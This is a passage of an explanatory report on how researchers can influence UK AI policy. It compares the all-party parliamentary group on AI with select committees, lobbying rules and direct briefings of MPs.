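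After that, the think tank answered quickly. It said it had made no communications that the law requires lobbyists to register, and that the parliamentary officers handled all contact with ministers for the groups it served. The Registrar closed the case on 23 October, finding that the think tank had not conducted unregistered lobbying, "based on assurances received".

The finding clears Big Innovation Centre of the specific charge, and slow replies are not evidence of lobbying. But the Registrar's chronology contains only letters and emails, so he seems to have relied on the think tank's own account.

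The Lobbying Act of 2014 also defines consultant lobbying narrowly, as communicating with a minister or a permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant in a department) for a paying client. Most of an APPG secretariat's work falls outside this definition because it brings supporters together with backbench MPs and peers. A secretariat could therefore sell access to every member of a group without having to register.

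Pressure to widen the law is growing. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a public standards watchdog, called for a broader lobbying register, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). But the commission wants to make it easier to see who is trying to influence ministers and senior officials. Unless the reform also covers ordinary MPs and peers, APPGs' own declarations will remain the main public record of who pays for access to parliamentarians through these groups.

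## Whether the group influences policy, compared with other routes

There is no public sign that APPG AI's evidence has changed a law or a government policy. This mostly supports critics, who doubt that APPGs have influence because the groups have no powers. Universities say that contact through an APPG can change what parliamentarians or the government do. Select committees have much stronger formal powers, but governments often respond to them late and reject some of their recommendations.

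### How a select committee differs from APPG AI

| | Select committee | APPG AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Anyone can answer a call for evidence; the committee chooses witnesses to question | Anyone can offer to speak or register to attend; the organisers choose the speakers |
| Effort | A written submission by a fixed deadline, and perhaps an hour or more of questions later | A short talk, with no written submission |
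| Public record | Published submissions, webcasts and full transcripts | A summary and partial transcript, sometimes months later |
| Legal protection | Parliamentary privilege | Only the ordinary law |
| Getting evidence | Can require witnesses and documents | Can only ask |
| Government reply | Expected within two months | Not expected |

Parliamentary privilege means that nobody can sue witnesses over what they tell a select committee. An APPG meeting is not a formal proceeding of Parliament, so its speakers don't have this protection. Most academics will never need it, but it would matter to a researcher who wanted to publicly accuse a company of hiding a dangerous test result.

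Select committees are also more open to junior researchers than their formality suggests. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, was one of two witnesses on the opening panel when the Commons inquiry into AI governance held its first public session on 25 January 2023. In the transcript, the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the chair asks him about a written submission he had sent in.

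Unlike an all-party group, a Commons select committee can require evidence, but it doesn't always get it quickly. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry. Its chair wrote to the institute's director to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to respond and had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

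### The human rights committee's inquiry into AI

In July 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to six members from each House, began examining whether existing law protects human rights from the effects of AI. The inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, gives 5 September as the deadline for submissions, so researchers had only the summer to write one. The committee received over 70 submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses, according to its final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

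Several academics took part. Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, was the committee's special adviser, which probably gave her more influence over the report than any witness had. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a submission from the research programme Responsible AI UK, urged caution about using AI to assess the age of young asylum seekers. Sarah Kiden, a research fellow with the programme at the University of Southampton, then appeared before the committee on 29 October, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records. The committee also invited the campaign group Privacy International to give oral evidence after its written submission, according to the group's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

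The committee also questioned people who could be held accountable for their answers. On the afternoon of 25 February 2026, it heard from executives at Meta and Microsoft, and then from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In APPG AI, by contrast, Meta has a seat on the board that advises on the programme.

The committee published its report on 14 September 2026, 14 months after it began. It found the law "patchy and confused", and said that companies developing AI have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations. The main ones appear in the committee's announcement, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026):

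- a dedicated AI Bill, with stricter duties for riskier systems
- a single independent regulator with powers to punish wrongdoing
- bans on uses that are incompatible with human rights, possibly including subliminal techniques
- approval in advance for other high-risk systems
- a duty on everyone in the supply chain, including developers, to check for unacceptable risks.

The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply. Ten signatories from campaign groups and a Cambridge research centre complained to the Prime Minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 17 November and published on 1 December. The two-month limit is a convention, so ministers face only criticism for breaking it, but it gave the campaigners a specific failure to criticise. By contrast, the government did not have to answer the five recommendations that the secretariat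 of APPG AI published after the January 2026 meeting.

### What governments do with committee reports

Even a government reply can lead to very little. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the main report of the inquiry at which Cohen spoke, came out on 28 May 2024. The government's reply, which the committee published as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025), did not appear until 10 January 2025. A general election in July explains much of the delay.

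SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that in that answer the government promised to give the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, a basis in law. Twenty months later the human rights committee found that the institute still had no statutory power and that developers worked with it voluntarily. A researcher who had argued for this change would have obtained a written commitment from the government but not the law itself.

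The 2017–18 Lords committee on AI did somewhat better. Lord Clement-Jones, who was also co-chairing APPG AI, led its nine months of work, in which it received 225 written submissions and held 22 evidence sessions. It made 74 recommendations in April 2018, and the government replied in June. That November, he told the Lords that the result was "a mixed scorecard" (Hansard, 2018). Ministers had accepted that public trust depends on an ethical approach and had committed to a national retraining scheme, but the Ministry of Defence kept a definition of autonomous weapons that he said no other country shared.

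It is also hard to tell whether a committee caused a change it had asked for. In May 2026 the government confirmed to a Lords committee that it no longer preferred a broad copyright exception for AI training, under which rights holders would have had to opt out. The committee's chair welcomed this but noted that ministers had already announced it in March (WiredGov, *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). Musicians, publishers and others had been campaigning against the exception for over a year.

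For researchers who work on advanced AI, select committees now also have a more relevant agenda than APPG AI. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, published a report on AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. For example, the government has no legal power to demand access to a model or to stop a company from releasing one. The same day, the committee opened a call for evidence on Britain's part in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

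### Looking for traces of APPG AI

The group describes itself in its current programme as "a recognisable forum in the AI policy ecosystem" (APPG AI, 2026). If politicians and officials relied on its briefs, some would probably have cited one in the group's first ten years. Web searches find no citations of the briefs in Hansard, select committee reports or government papers. Such searches can miss a footnote in a long document, so a few citations may exist.

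The group is also missing from places where it would have been easy to mention. *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, has a section on recent AI reports. The contents page lists five, none by APPG AI, although Clement-Jones led both the committee and the group. Allison Gardner, the present co-chair, spoke in a debate on technology sovereignty, also the subject of the group's May 2026 meeting. In her speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty Debate*, she asked how the government would choose who benefits from its £500 million fund for British AI and whether smaller firms would get enough support, but she didn't mention the group.

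This is weak evidence, because politicians often use what they have heard without crediting anyone. But it means a researcher who speaks to APPG AI can't expect to find out whether their contribution was useful.

Poor timing may be part of the reason. The government's consultation on its 2023 AI white paper, which set out its plans for regulation, closed on 21 June. The group discussed the white paper on 13 June, but APPG AI's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) is dated July, too late to be a response to the consultation. The group or its speakers could have submitted their views separately.

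The best evidence of direct access to government is a meeting on 26 February 2024, which the secretariat wrote up in APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024). Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, explained the government's plans. He said he had volunteered to come after seeing Stephen Metcalfe, then the group's co-chair. He told the meeting that the most capable AI systems would eventually need binding rules, but that the government's approach was voluntary for now.

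Representatives of two companies then responded. Zoe Webster of BT said suppliers struggled to answer basic questions about the AI systems they sold. She wanted the government to turn the voluntary commitments from the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety into legal duties sooner, and to have companies in every sector report incidents. (The secretariat's "creative transcript" reads "instant reporting".) Yatin Mahandru of Cognizant doubted that publicly funded regulators could keep pace with private companies. The agenda listed a reply from the minister to both.

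The group can put a minister in a room with people who disagree with parts of his policy, which is more than most researchers could arrange. But the government had published that policy 20 days before the meeting, and no academic was on the agenda. Webster's request for incident reporting also seems to have had little effect. In November 2026, Byrne's committee identified the lack of mandatory reporting as one of ten gaps.

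### The indirect path through people

Supporters of the group could reply that it works by educating parliamentarians, who then use what they have learned on official committees. Some members have belonged to both. Register entries in Parallel Parliament show that the Bishop of Oxford was an officer of APPG AI while he sat on the Lords AI committee. Counting Clement-Jones, two of the committee's 13 members were officers of the group. Metcalfe and Carol Monaghan, then one of the group's vice-chairs, both sat on the Commons inquiry into AI governance.

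Metcalfe declared his role in the group as an interest at the inquiry's first session. According to the Science and Technology Committee transcript, he said he had started the group in 2016 because he worried about AI replacing people, including his constituents. Six or seven years on, he said, "we have not really seen any impact", and AI had instead augmented the way people work. He may have learned this from the group's speakers or just as easily from a newspaper.

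At least one outside researcher, the academic Dan O'Hara, followed the same route. He attended APPG AI's meetings for about a year, during which the Lords set up their AI committee. He and three colleagues then submitted written evidence to the committee. They could have done this without his attending the meetings, because the committee's call for evidence was open to everyone.

The overlap doesn't show that the group influenced the committees. MPs and peers who care about AI tend to join both, and they would probably have asked for committee seats even without the group. In some cases, the committee work came before the role in the group. Lord Holmes of Richmond sat on the Lords AI committee and became a vice-chair of APPG AI in November 2018, seven months after the committee reported. Dawn Butler questioned witnesses at the Commons inquiry a year before she became a vice-chair.

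The group's effect on its members' later work is also hard to isolate. Holmes introduced a private bill to regulate AI, and at its main debate in March 2024 he thanked "all the organisations" that had sent briefings or met him (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). He was still pressing for a law in June 2026, when he secured a short debate on the subject (Hansard, 2026). His years in the group may have helped, but so may his time on the committee and everyone who briefed him.

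Lord Fairfax of Cameron, whom APPG AI (2025) lists as a member, secured a Lords debate in January 2026. He warned of human extinction from superintelligence and feared there might be only about five years to act (Hansard, 2026). APPG AI has paid little attention to extinction in its programme, so he probably got this concern elsewhere.

More convincing evidence would be a member saying that a talk at the group prompted a parliamentary question or an amendment, or a committee inviting a witness because its members had heard them speak at the group. Neither seems to be on record for APPG AI.

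### When other APPGs have had an effect

Some APPGs have had a much more visible influence. In 2018 the APPG on British Muslims proposed a definition of Islamophobia as a type of racism. The Labour Party, the Liberal Democrats and many local councils adopted it. The Conservative government rejected it in 2019, so the group influenced parties and councils but did not change national policy.

In January 2020 the APPG for Roadside Rescue and Recovery called for a halt to new smart motorways, which use the hard shoulder as a traffic lane. The government paused them in January 2022 and cancelled plans for new ones in 2023. The group, bereaved families and journalists all helped draw attention to the danger. But the government made the pause in response to a report by the Commons Transport Committee, which, as a select committee, was entitled to a formal response.

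Both groups asked for one thing that others could adopt or refuse. APPG AI covers topics from photonics to welfare payments, and its recommendations are often as broad as a call for the UK to lead in agentic AI. It would be hard for a minister to carry out that advice, or for anyone to check whether it had worked.

The closest precedent for AI safety researchers is the APPG for Future Generations, which drew on specialists in existential risk. There seems to be no independent assessment of what it achieved.

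### Briefing MPs directly

Researchers can also bypass both kinds of body and ask MPs and peers for a meeting. The fullest account of this comes from García Martínez, the ControlAI adviser, who briefed over 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held eight more meetings with staff alone.

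She began by looking for members with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. Cold emails worked better than she expected, and many recipients thought a 45-minute briefing was worth their time. She usually went with one colleague. They would start with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and let the parliamentarian read the list of signatories. They then explained how developers train AI systems and why they don't fully understand the results. They also brought polling and newspaper articles, which many members asked to keep.

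At the end, they asked the parliamentarian to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, and one in three did. People had told García Martínez at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such a strongly worded statement. She found that parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so signatures were a better measure of support than their reactions in meetings. She later said they had briefed more than 140 lawmakers, and ControlAI now lists more than 100 supporters.

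Some meetings were harder. One staff member had found ChatGPT good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. In a private meeting, García Martínez could ask people why they held such views and respond to their reasons. A speaker on a crowded APPG AI panel has much less chance to do this.

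This success rate has no equivalent in APPG AI's record, but the figures come from the campaign itself, and parliamentarians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email. Seventy 45-minute briefings also require more than 50 hours of meetings, not counting preparation, travel or follow-up. García Martínez did this as her job, while a researcher with teaching and papers to write might manage five briefings.

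Signing a statement is also much easier for a politician than changing the law. ControlAI wants an independent regulator and licences for training the most powerful models, and Britain has neither. Two parliamentary committees called for new AI laws in the autumn of 2026, and ControlAI's briefings may have made such calls more acceptable. But many other organisations were also pressing for regulation, so nobody can say how much ControlAI contributed.
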